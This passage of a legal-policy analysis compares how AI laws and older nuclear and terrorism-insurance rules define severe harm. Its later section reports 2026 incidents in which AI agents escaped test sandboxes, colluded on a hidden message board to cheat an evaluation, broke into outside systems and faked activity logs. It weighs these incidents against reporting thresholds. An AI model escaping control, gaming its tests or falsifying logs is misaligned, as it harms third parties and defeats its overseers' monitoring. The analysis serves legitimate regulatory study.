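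Guidance can therefore make a standard nearly as predictable as a rule, but only on the questions it covers and for decisions completed before the guidance changes. Guidance on "systemic risk" has done this for computing power and partly for pathways, but has done very little to clarify magnitude, which Kaplow's reasoning suggested specifying first.

### Rules as allocations of power

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), treated rules as a way to allocate power. An official bound by a rule may not reopen a question the rule settles, even when the result looks wrong in a particular case, because the people who wrote the rule have already decided it. A standard leaves that decision to the official. On this view, a society might choose a rule even if it expects officials to judge well, because it wants someone else to have the power.

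Seen this way, the EU's definition divides power among several bodies:

| Source of content | Who decides | Legal force | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of systemic risk | Parliament and Council | Binding but open | New legislation |
| The 10^25 presumption | Parliament and Council | Binding but rebuttable | A formal act of the Commission |
| Designation of a model | Commission | Binding on its developer | Reassessment after six months |
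| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding on developers | The Commission amends or withdraws them |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts and signatories | Voluntary | Revision, or replacement by technical standards |
| Judgment | Court of Justice | Authoritative | A later judgment or new legislation |

The Commission decides in two of the six rows and can change the number in a third. Until the Court rules on what "significant" means, the Commission also has the main say on that, because no other authority enforces these duties. Whether the open wording is wise therefore depends largely on how far lawmakers should trust the Commission to interpret it.

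Expertise is one reason to trust the Commission. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can acquire specialist knowledge more easily than legislatures and can update detailed definitions faster. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report. According to the Act's preamble, people may also understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, so a legislature that fixed every detail in 2024 would have had less information than regulators could have later.

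Discretion also lets officials respond to dangers that lawmakers didn't expect. In 2024 the Commission's examples of systemic risk included weapons development, loss of control, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and warned that biological weapons might follow. The Commission could shift its attention this way without an amendment to the Act.

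Fixed numbers are also easier to game. Under the guidelines, a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one doesn't have to count the computing power used to train the large one. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations and stays inside the company, while the small one took 4 × 10^24 and goes on sale. The small model is below the threshold even if it is almost as capable. A rule based only on the threshold would exempt it, but the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

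These advantages are strongest for deciding which models to cover and weaker for deciding how many deaths are significant, because that isn't a technical question. An AI expert can estimate how likely a model is to help someone kill 40 people, but has no special authority to say whether 40 deaths are significant. Elected lawmakers arguably have a better claim to decide that, even if they would do it by bargaining over round numbers.

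Discretion risks uneven enforcement. Two developers with equally dangerous models may be treated differently because only one signed the Code. The Commission's explanation, that it knows less about what the other developer does, is reasonable. But the prospect of extra scrutiny also pressures developers to sign a voluntary document. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

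Pressure can also come from industry or politics. The AI Office, which supervises these developers, is part of the Commission, a political body with many other aims. The Commission describes the Act as promoting the use of AI as well as protecting people. An official who finds a risk "significant" may delay a product that European companies want, and colleagues elsewhere in the Commission may object.

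There is little evidence of such pressure. The Commission changed its draft computing threshold for general-purpose models after a public consultation, but that threshold isn't the one for systemic risk. The Commission also gave a technical reason for the change, which was that the smaller models among its examples came from non-commercial research groups and weren't representative.

However, pressure on how officials interpret an open term would be harder to detect. The Commission has to adopt a formal, public act to raise the 10^25 threshold. If officials privately decide that a possible loss of €2 billion isn't significant and take no action, outsiders may never know. Publishing the reasons for decisions, including decisions not to act, would reduce this danger. It would also help developers predict later decisions, so it would help with both of the main objections to discretion.

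### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

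Craswell and Calfee's analysis suggests that a large penalty and an uncertain standard can together lead people to take too much care. A developer facing a possible €600 million fine might treat even minor risks as systemic.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes one set about safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

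On 11 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents. The spokesman's phrase added another undefined degree of severity, since developers now also have to guess which cases count as "extreme".

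In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said requests for information were the first step and investigations could follow.

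These requests suggest that the Commission takes autonomous cyberattacks seriously even when nobody has died. They don't show how much harm it considers significant, and none of the requests or statements reported by early December 2026 gives a figure for severity. The Commission might have asked about Europe because of the words "Union market", or just to learn which incidents fall within its jurisdiction. A request for information also isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

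### The same words in an American court

If a federal law in the United States used the same words, a different body could have the power to decide what they mean. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from 1984, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

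Suppose Congress enacted the phrase "significant impact" and an agency announced that ten deaths were enough. Under *Chevron*, a developer that preferred a threshold of 50 deaths would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable. After *Loper Bright*, it would only need to convince a judge that another reading was better. Developers could then rely less on agency guidance and would have to pay lawyers to predict how judges in several courts might rule.

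Congress could keep the power with the agency by expressly authorizing it to define the term. *Loper Bright* still requires courts to respect such an authorization, provided the agency stays within its authority. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had a similar structure for reporting duties. It described dangerous models in broad terms, told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions, and used 10^26 operations as a temporary threshold. Courts could still apply the major questions doctrine to a statute built this way, and look for clear authorization before letting an agency decide matters of vast economic or political importance.

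The contrast with Europe is limited, because the Court of Justice also has the final word on what the AI Act means. But EU courts usually leave the Commission more room on complex technical assessments and look mainly for manifest errors. Judging whether a model matches the most advanced ones is probably such an assessment. The Court would decide whether "Union market" covers a local disaster without deferring to the Commission, because that is a question of law.

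## Three Mile Island and the Boston Marathon bombing: severity definitions applied to real events

The AI definitions examined so far are too new to have much of a record in actual disasters, but two older American definitions have one. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, gives claimants special help after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The nuclear regulator had to decide whether the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was one. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) has the federal government share insurers' losses after an "act of terrorism", and the US Treasury had to consider whether the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing met that definition.

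### From "substantial" to numbers

Congress defined an extraordinary nuclear occurrence in open terms. The regulator must find that an event released a "substantial" amount of radioactive material or radiation beyond the plant's site, and that it has caused or probably will cause "substantial damages" there. But Congress also told the regulator to establish written criteria, so the agency had to turn the standard into something close to a rule before any accident happened. It did so in 1968. The current text, in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, an online edition of the federal regulations, sets these thresholds:

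| Part of the test | What is enough to meet it |
|---|---|
| Substantial release: dose | A person offsite received, could have received or might receive more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin |
| Substantial release: contamination | At least 100 square metres of offsite property exceed set levels, such as 4 millirads an hour of beta or gamma radiation on land unconnected with the plant's operator |
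| Substantial damages: injury | Five or more people offsite die or go to hospital within 30 days, with objective clinical evidence of injury from the material |
| Substantial damages: money | Losses reach $2.5 million for one person, $5 million in total, or $5,000 each for at least 50 people who together lose at least $1 million |

A rem measures radiation dose by its effect on the body. Meeting the criterion in either of the first two rows counts as a substantial release, and meeting the criterion in either of the last two counts as substantial damages. An event must meet both parts of the test. The dollar figures haven't changed since 1968, so inflation has lowered the real threshold. SB 1047 avoided that problem by adjusting its $500 million figure every year.

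The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in its ruling on Three Mile Island (NRC, 1980) that after a positive finding, claimants no longer have to prove negligence, defendants can't argue that a claimant contributed to the injury, and people have longer to sue. The finding doesn't award anyone money, and claimants must still prove their injury, its cause and the size of their loss.

Suppose a resident claims $100,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of proving causation and loss. If she also has to prove negligence, and has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, her claim is worth $40,000 on average. After a finding of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, she no longer has to prove negligence, and her claim is worth $80,000 on average.

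### A year to reach a negative answer

The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979. It badly damaged the reactor and released detectable radiation, and Pennsylvania's governor advised some people within five miles to leave. The regulations call for a public notice if the Commission doesn't expect to have enough information within seven days of learning of an event. The Commission published its notice on 23 July, after its staff recommended a formal decision. It then appointed a staff panel, held a hearing in Harrisburg where seven people spoke, and invited comments on the panel's report.

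Under the regulations, the Commission has 90 days from the notice to decide, after which an event counts as not extraordinary unless the Commission extends the deadline. The Commission extended it repeatedly. The NRC's *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980) moved it to 14 March 1980, and a second order under the same title moved it to 18 April. On 16 April, 385 days after the accident and 268 days after the notice, the Commission ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

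The highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 75 millirem, less than half of one per cent of the 20 rem whole-body threshold. But the regulations cover people who "could have been" exposed as well as those who were, so the panel also had to decide where such a person might have stood and for how long.

The panel made assumptions that favoured the claimants. It estimated doses for a person outdoors at the worst spots just beyond the site, and for a person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest. It added a generous allowance for measurement error and ignored evidence that the dosimeters had read too high. It calculated doses both from the reactor's releases and from instrument readings. Even the upper-bound estimates, some of which required a person to be in two places at once, were generally about a tenth of the thresholds.

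Lawyers for the plaintiffs in a class action proposed a still more extreme case. They argued that a child's thyroid dose could reach the threshold if the child stayed at the site boundary, downwind of the plant, throughout the roughly six weeks of iodine releases. The Commission refused to base a finding on such an unrealistic scenario. It might have been right, but the threshold of 30 couldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whose dose to measure.

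The panel also had to interpret the words around the number. It had to choose a boundary for "offsite", though the options were less than 100 feet apart at the points nearest the plant. It also had to decide when the accident ended. It chose 9 May, when releases had returned to permitted levels, and treated any later release as a separate event. SB 53's "single incident" could require a similar choice after an AI disaster that lasts for weeks.

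The Commission then treated the thresholds as a guide to the meaning of "substantial" rather than as rigid levels, because radiation measurements always contain errors. It would have found a substantial release if reasonable calculations had put someone's dose in the tens of rem, but not if an estimate reached that range only on extreme assumptions. An estimated dose of 19 rem might therefore have qualified despite the written threshold of 20. This flexibility let the Commission use judgment when data were uncertain, but it somewhat reduced the certainty that the numbers were supposed to provide.

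### Damage without much radiation

Regulators set the thresholds for the release half of the test so low that they thought an event was extremely unlikely to cause the substantial damages required by the other half without also exceeding them. Three Mile Island came close to doing that. The accident wrecked a reactor and led to an evacuation, but released little radiation outside the site.

The Commission decided only the first half of the test. It called an explicit finding on damages "almost impossible to reach". Insurers had already paid most of the direct costs of the evacuation, but plaintiffs also claimed for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, and putting figures on those could take years of litigation. The Commission also doubted that Congress meant to count losses that radiation hadn't caused.

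Causation is difficult here even with a dollar threshold. The regulations count losses from protective actions "appropriate" to reduce or avoid exposure, so the cost of a sensible evacuation appears to qualify. An evacuation may have been appropriate given what people knew that week, even if the doses turned out to be tiny. A court could face the same question if a hospital shut down its network because an AI system seemed to have broken in, and engineers later found that it hadn't.

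Later payments suggest that the accident might have passed the financial test. *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (Travers, 2000), a paper by the NRC's senior staff official, reports that payments for damages and expenses had exceeded $70 million by 2000, mostly because of the evacuation. That total is more than 14 times the $5 million threshold, but it includes expenses as well as damages, and the Commission never ruled on which payments counted.

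The release threshold decided the case. If the Commission had applied only the word "substantial", the claimants could have cited the evacuation and the national alarm, and the Commission itself acknowledged that the accident was extraordinary in the ordinary sense of the word. Because the rule set a written threshold of 20 rem, that argument did not help them.

### Twenty-one years on a petition

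In July 1979 the advocacy group Public Citizen and an allied project, acting for five local residents, petitioned the NRC to declare the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and to change the criteria. The Commission partly sympathized with the second request. It said in its 1980 ruling that the accident had exposed problems with the criteria, and in 1985 it proposed three replacements.

Two of the proposals would have cut the whole-body threshold from 20 rem to 5. They would also have replaced estimates of financial loss with facts that officials could establish quickly, such as how many people had evacuated or lost their jobs. The third would have merged the two halves of the test, so that an estimated dose of more than 10 rads in the air over 24 hours, for example, would have been enough by itself.

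The proposals were meant to solve problems of proof. Doctors can't always distinguish mild radiation sickness from the physical effects of stress, so "objective clinical evidence" may not be conclusive. Counting evacuees takes days, while reliably estimating lost property value can take years. But the easier measures fit the law's purpose less well. Under the third proposal, an accident could have qualified without injuring anyone or damaging anything, and the NRC concluded that this conflicted with the statute's two-part test.

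Eight of the ten commenters who took a position on changing the criteria wanted to keep them. Some argued that the criteria were fine and that the Commission had struggled in 1980 because the accident wasn't serious enough. Travers found the case for keeping the criteria persuasive and was confident that experts could now estimate financial losses in time. The commenters' argument is convincing for the release thresholds, which the accident clearly missed, but less so for damages, where the Commission had been unable to give an answer.

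The NRC rejected the petition in 2000. Public Citizen complained about the wait in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), though most of the delay concerned the request to rewrite the criteria, which the NRC had given a low priority. A numerical rule can thus stay in force for decades after the agency that wrote it has publicly doubted it.

The lower dose threshold of 5 rem would have brought the NRC's criteria closer to federal guidelines on when to start protective measures such as evacuation. The NRC rejected it partly on the grounds that a threshold for moving people out of danger should be cautious, while a threshold for changing the rules of a lawsuit should be met only by exceptional events. This reasoning is also relevant to AI laws that use a single definition for several purposes.

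### The Boston bombing and the missing decision

Congress passed TRIA in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to stop offering terrorism cover. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the two conditions for certifying an event. The first is a standard about motive: the attackers must have been trying to coerce the American public or to influence the government by coercion. The second is a rule that the event must have caused at least $5 million in losses on eligible types of insurance. In 2013 the Treasury Secretary could certify an event only with the agreement of the Secretary of State and the Attorney General.

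On 15 April 2013 two bombs near the marathon's finish line killed three people and injured more than 260, according to Insurance Journal (2023). President Obama and other politicians called the attack terrorism, but it was small for insurance purposes. NECN's *Back Bay Awaits “Terrorism” Insurance Ruling After Boston Marathon Attack* reported an early estimate of $1.9 million in property damage, and Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* put property and casualty losses at around $2.5 million. Massachusetts officials later gave GAO a figure of $2.1 million.

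The figures are low partly because TRIA covers commercial property and casualty insurance but not health or life insurance, so much of the cost of treating the injured didn't count. SB 53's casualty threshold, by contrast, would be met if at least 51 of the 260 injuries were serious.

All three estimates were below $5 million, so the Treasury could have ruled out certification as soon as it trusted the numbers, but it announced no such ruling. In September 2014, 17 months after the attack, a spokesperson said the Secretary had not determined that there had been an "act of terrorism" under TRIA. WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that the Treasury had reviewed the events and had not found an act of terrorism, but Insurance Journal (2014) stressed that the statement was not a conclusive ruling and quoted a lawyer who thought the Secretary might not have decided yet.

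The Treasury had looked into the bombing internally, as GAO later learned, but hadn't told the public about the inquiry or its decision against a formal review. GAO attributed the lack of certification to the $5 million floor. Insurance Journal wrote in 2023 that the industry and the public had never learned the reason. GAO's report had given it three years earlier, but the Treasury had not announced it when insurers needed it.

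### Why silence mattered to shops and insurers

Certification mattered in Boston because private insurance policies used the statutory definition. Many covered or excluded "certified" acts of terrorism, so a ruling meant to protect the Treasury's budget also affected ordinary claims. Certification wouldn't have brought Boston any federal money, because the programme at the time shared losses only if they exceeded $100 million in total.

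Suppose two neighbouring shops each suffered $50,000 of damage, and only one had bought terrorism cover. If the Treasury certified the attack, that shop's insurer would pay and the other's probably wouldn't. If the Treasury decided not to certify it, the shop without terrorism cover could have a good claim under its ordinary policy, depending on the wording. The legal blog InsureReinsure pointed out that some terrorism exclusions apply whether or not the government certifies anything. With no ruling, both insurers had to guess whether they owed payment.

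Insurance Journal (2015) reported that a group of risk managers complained about this uncertainty and wanted a better certification process. The National Law Review noted early on that the bombers' motives were unclear and that certification might therefore never happen. It also reported that only about 60 per cent of businesses had bought cover for certified acts, so certification could have hurt many of the others.

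A business owner named Geyer had terrorism cover and claimed $9,000. According to WGBH, his insurer refused to pay because the government hadn't certified the attack, and he cancelled the cover. Cancelling makes sense if he expected the Treasury to make no decision after the next small attack either. But a lawyer told NECN that business owners may misunderstand terrorism cover, which mainly stops an insurer from refusing a claim because terrorism caused the loss. Geyer's case is a single example, and the wording of his policy may have mattered as much as the lack of a Treasury decision.

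Policies and some state laws set deadlines for paying claims, so an insurer that waited for the Treasury to decide on certification risked missing them, although Treasury officials said that states could extend the deadlines. An insurer that paid too early might have had trouble recovering the money from its reinsurer, since some reinsurance contracts also depend on certification. Four of the five insurers that GAO interviewed worried about not knowing which claims to pay, but five is a very small sample.

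### A new procedure with the same gap

In 2015 Congress told the Treasury to study the certification process and consider a "reasonable timeline". Seven of the nine public comments asked for one. The Treasury decided that a rigid deadline would leave the Secretary too little flexibility to gather information, and promised better communication instead.

The Treasury's December 2016 rule requires a public notice within 30 days after the Secretary begins a formal review, and another within five business days after a decision to certify. But there is no deadline for starting the review. The Treasury first makes an internal inquiry, which it can end without telling anyone. GAO concluded that the Treasury could therefore again say nothing publicly after an attack like the one in Boston. It recommended that the Treasury announce when it is considering an event, and the Treasury agreed. By early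 2020, the Treasury had not certified any event, and none had reached the public stage of review.

Once the body that runs Britain's terrorism insurance scheme asks for a review, the Treasury has 21 days to decide whether an attack qualifies. The limit was ten days until 2015, when the government lengthened it to give the police more time to establish whether an attack met the definition. Like the Americans, British officials had to balance accuracy against speed, but they did so in advance, so businesses know when to expect an answer.

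### Time, proof, discretion and planning

| | Three Mile Island | Boston Marathon bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | 385 days | No formal decision |
| Work of proof | Staff panel, public hearing and two technical analyses | A total of insured losses; no public inquiry into motive |
| Discretion | How to read the thresholds and whom to treat as exposed | Whether to open a review and when, and how to judge motive |
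| Effect on planning | Claimants and the court learned which legal rules applied | Insurers and policyholders had to act without a ruling |

Kaplow's model assumes that a rule lowers adjudication costs. It may well have done so at Three Mile Island, because a panel with no thresholds would have had to argue about how much radiation is substantial as well as how much there was. But although the rule narrowed the dispute, the Commission still took more than a year to confirm that doses were far below the threshold. A drafter who sets a numerical threshold should expect officials to spend time on the measurements it requires.

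The Boston floor took much less work to apply, because insurers routinely total their claims, whereas nobody routinely records the dose a person could have received at a particular fence. Even so, the three loss estimates varied by about 30 per cent. If losses had been around $5 million, a similar spread would have run from roughly $4.5 million to $6 million, and the Treasury would have had to choose a method before it could apply the rule.

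Both events fell short of a numerical threshold, so the NRC didn't have to value mental suffering and the Treasury didn't have to decide what the bombers wanted. Numerical thresholds are especially useful for ruling events out. Officials would still have had to answer those harder questions if an event had exceeded the thresholds, so a positive finding would probably take longer than these two cases suggest.

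The $5 million rule was enough to give a negative answer, so open wording alone doesn't explain the Treasury's silence. The difference was procedural, because the nuclear regulations treat inaction as a "no" after 90 days unless the regulator publicly extends the time, whereas TRIA lets a case stay open indefinitely. A legislature could attach a deadline and a default answer to either a rule or a standard, but if the default is "no", an agency that prefers not to act can get that answer just by waiting.

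Judicial review could also force an answer, but it takes time. Congress barred courts from reviewing the NRC's finding partly so that claimants would know their legal position quickly. The claimants still waited a year for the finding and could not challenge it.

### Compensation after the event, precautions before it

The nuclear and terrorism definitions are applied to losses that have already happened, whereas most AI severity definitions set out which risks a developer should assess or reduce beforehand. The NRC had dosimeter readings and the Treasury could ask for claims totals, but a developer with an unreleased model has only forecasts. Disputes about measurement are therefore likely to be worse under the AI laws.

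The two cases also provide no evidence on whether a clear threshold leads to better precautions. The nuclear regulations expressly separate these criteria from safety limits, so an operator had no reason to design a reactor around them. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to plan around the definition.

Incident reporting is a closer parallel because it also starts with something that has happened, but it allows much less time. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report. Fifteen days into the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's releases had not yet returned to permitted levels, and the Commission's request to the public for information was still more than three months away. A company in that position would have to rely on early readings and its own guess about what they meant to decide whether to report.

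## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and harms that change with capabilities

SB 53's reporting duty had its first prominent test within a year of taking effect. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 agents joined the attack.

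The same month, Anthropic said that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also mentions a disclosure by Meta and a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

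The known harm was small, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the campaign against Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions any injury or gives a figure for financial losses.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The July breach fits two of the pathways in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But no known loss comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion, so the breach was not a catastrophe under the Act.

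Reporting depends on a separate definition, that of a "critical safety incident". An event is reportable if it meets any one of the definition's four criteria. The wording below follows AGORA's copy of the Act, and the answers apply that wording but are not an official ruling.

| Limb | The July breach | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury | No known injury | Clearly no |
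| Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Two pathways fit, but the scale doesn't | Almost certainly no |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Control was lost, but no known injury | Clearly no |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents interfered with logs | Arguable |

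The first and third limbs have a far lower threshold than the definition of catastrophic risk, because one bodily injury is enough to meet it. If a developer lost control of a model and a technician broke an arm as a result, the developer would have to report the incident. An attack by 700 agents that injures nobody doesn't meet either limb.

The third limb, which covers escapes that injure people, would be almost pointless if the second limb already made any harm from an escaped model reportable. This weakens the argument that a catastrophic risk materializes under the second limb as soon as the dangerous conduct happens, so that any resulting harm counts.

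The fourth limb requires no injury or damage. Mission Local reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Greenblatt describes attempts to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the program that scored the test. False logs could well subvert a developer's monitoring. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. The Act doesn't say whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

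Only the fourth limb has an exception for evaluations, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED describes the law more broadly, as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to elicit deception of the company that runs it. If an agent in such a test caused someone's death, the third limb could still apply.

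The hardest phrase to apply is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the Act gives no baseline. The models were as capable the day before the breach as the day after, so OpenAI could argue that the breach revealed a risk without increasing it. The state could compare the models with earlier ones and argue that the breach demonstrated an increase that had already happened. Even an agreed estimate might not settle whether an increase is material. If experts raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the estimated risk would be ten times as high but would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

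### The official answer

California officials treated the breach as not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, applies the same conclusion to the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta.

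Snow didn't explain in his reported answer how he read the fourth limb. He gave the answer 16 days before METR and Redwood published their analysis of the agents' behaviour. However, OpenAI had described the secret message board at a conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Snow's answer is good evidence of how the office reads the Act, but it wouldn't bind a court. The state's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the breach.

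The narrow definition was deliberate, at least in part. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The injury requirements in the first and third limbs probably come from that amendment.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. His claim is reasonable, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so the state would have faced the same argument about baselines.

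### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- A person's death, or serious harm to a person's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
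- Serious harm to property or the environment.

On the known facts, the July breach clearly didn't meet the first. It probably didn't meet the second either. Even if a platform that hosts AI tools counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption would have to be irreversible, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own.

The third is more promising, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. When KQED reported on the breach in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data about customers or partners. If they had taken Europeans' personal data, a regulator could argue that the breach led to an infringement. The other three categories require "serious" harm to health, infrastructure or property, but an infringement doesn't have to be serious, so taking one person's records might be enough.

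Harm to property is arguable for a different reason. Someone would have to decide whether compromised credentials and databases count as harmed property and, because the Act gives no figure, how large a clean-up bill must be to count as serious.

The Act also may not have applied at all. It generally excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, and OpenAI says that an internal-only research model primarily drove the attack. Virkkunen later said that the companies had reported incidents, but didn't say which part of the definition they thought applied.

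The voluntary Code of Practice covers more than the four results. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. These breaches include cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights without authorization. Signatories still have to judge which breaches are serious, but a breach can be reportable even if it causes no injury or irreversible failure.

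### Small harm and bad news

Many people who studied the July breach worried more about later incidents than about the damage to Hugging Face. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last. The lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws also called it a warning, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said that much essential infrastructure was at risk if researchers couldn't reliably control their models.

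A threshold based on outcomes doesn't capture that kind of information. Suppose agents break into a water company's control system, look around and leave. Nobody is hurt, and the only consequence is a week of work for the security team. An engineer would learn that the next intruder might be able to poison a city, but the event would be trivial under a test based on deaths and financial losses.

This matters for SB 53 in particular because one of its aims is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing the Act, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing information for later laws. One of the tasks the report lists as still ahead for California is making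 sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

In July the public depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Mission Local reports a longer window, starting on 26 June, but also that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. It adds that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Other developers could have had similar incidents without announcing them, since no law required them to do so.

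SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their frameworks must cover models that circumvent oversight. A breach with no casualties could be important evidence in such an assessment, but the developer decides how much about the breach to put in the summary.

An open standard, such as a duty to report any "significant increase in risk", could cover the July breach directly, but it wouldn't tell the developer when to file. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a 15-day reporting period had started at the end of May, the state would have received a report about a month before the attack. But a company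 that hadn't understood the signs could have sincerely believed that it had nothing to report until July.

OpenAI has since proposed a trigger based on conduct. According to Engadget, it wants SB 53 to require monitoring for "potential serious incidents", which it describes as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Staff could often determine within days whether a model had entered a system without the owner's permission, and they wouldn't need to forecast a death toll.

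As quoted, though, the proposal concerns monitoring and doesn't mention reports to the state. It also closely fits the facts of the last incident. An agent that disabled a hospital's network without reading any confidential data might fall outside it, even though this would endanger patients more than a data leak would.

A reporting trigger that doesn't require harm will produce more reports than one that does. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An agency could easily read 44 reports, but a legal duty to report would add cases that companies now keep private. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, which also requires some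 way to decide which are worst.

### Which parts of a definition age

The incidents were new, but the words lawmakers used in 2025 stayed the same. Some of those words will last much better than others.

| Element | What changes | Effect if nobody amends it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Developers need less computing power for the same capability | Misses more dangerous models |
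| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Very little | Keeps its meaning |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | Inflation | Covers progressively smaller losses |
| List of pathways | Models become able to do harm in new ways | Misses new kinds of disaster |
| "No meaningful human oversight" | People supervise agents less closely | Covers more conduct |
| Exclusion for public information | More dangerous information becomes public | Excludes more |

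The compute threshold becomes outdated fastest because it is only indirectly related to danger. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would need about 6 × 10^24 in 2030. Its developer would then be well below California's threshold, even though the model would be just as able to help with a weapon.

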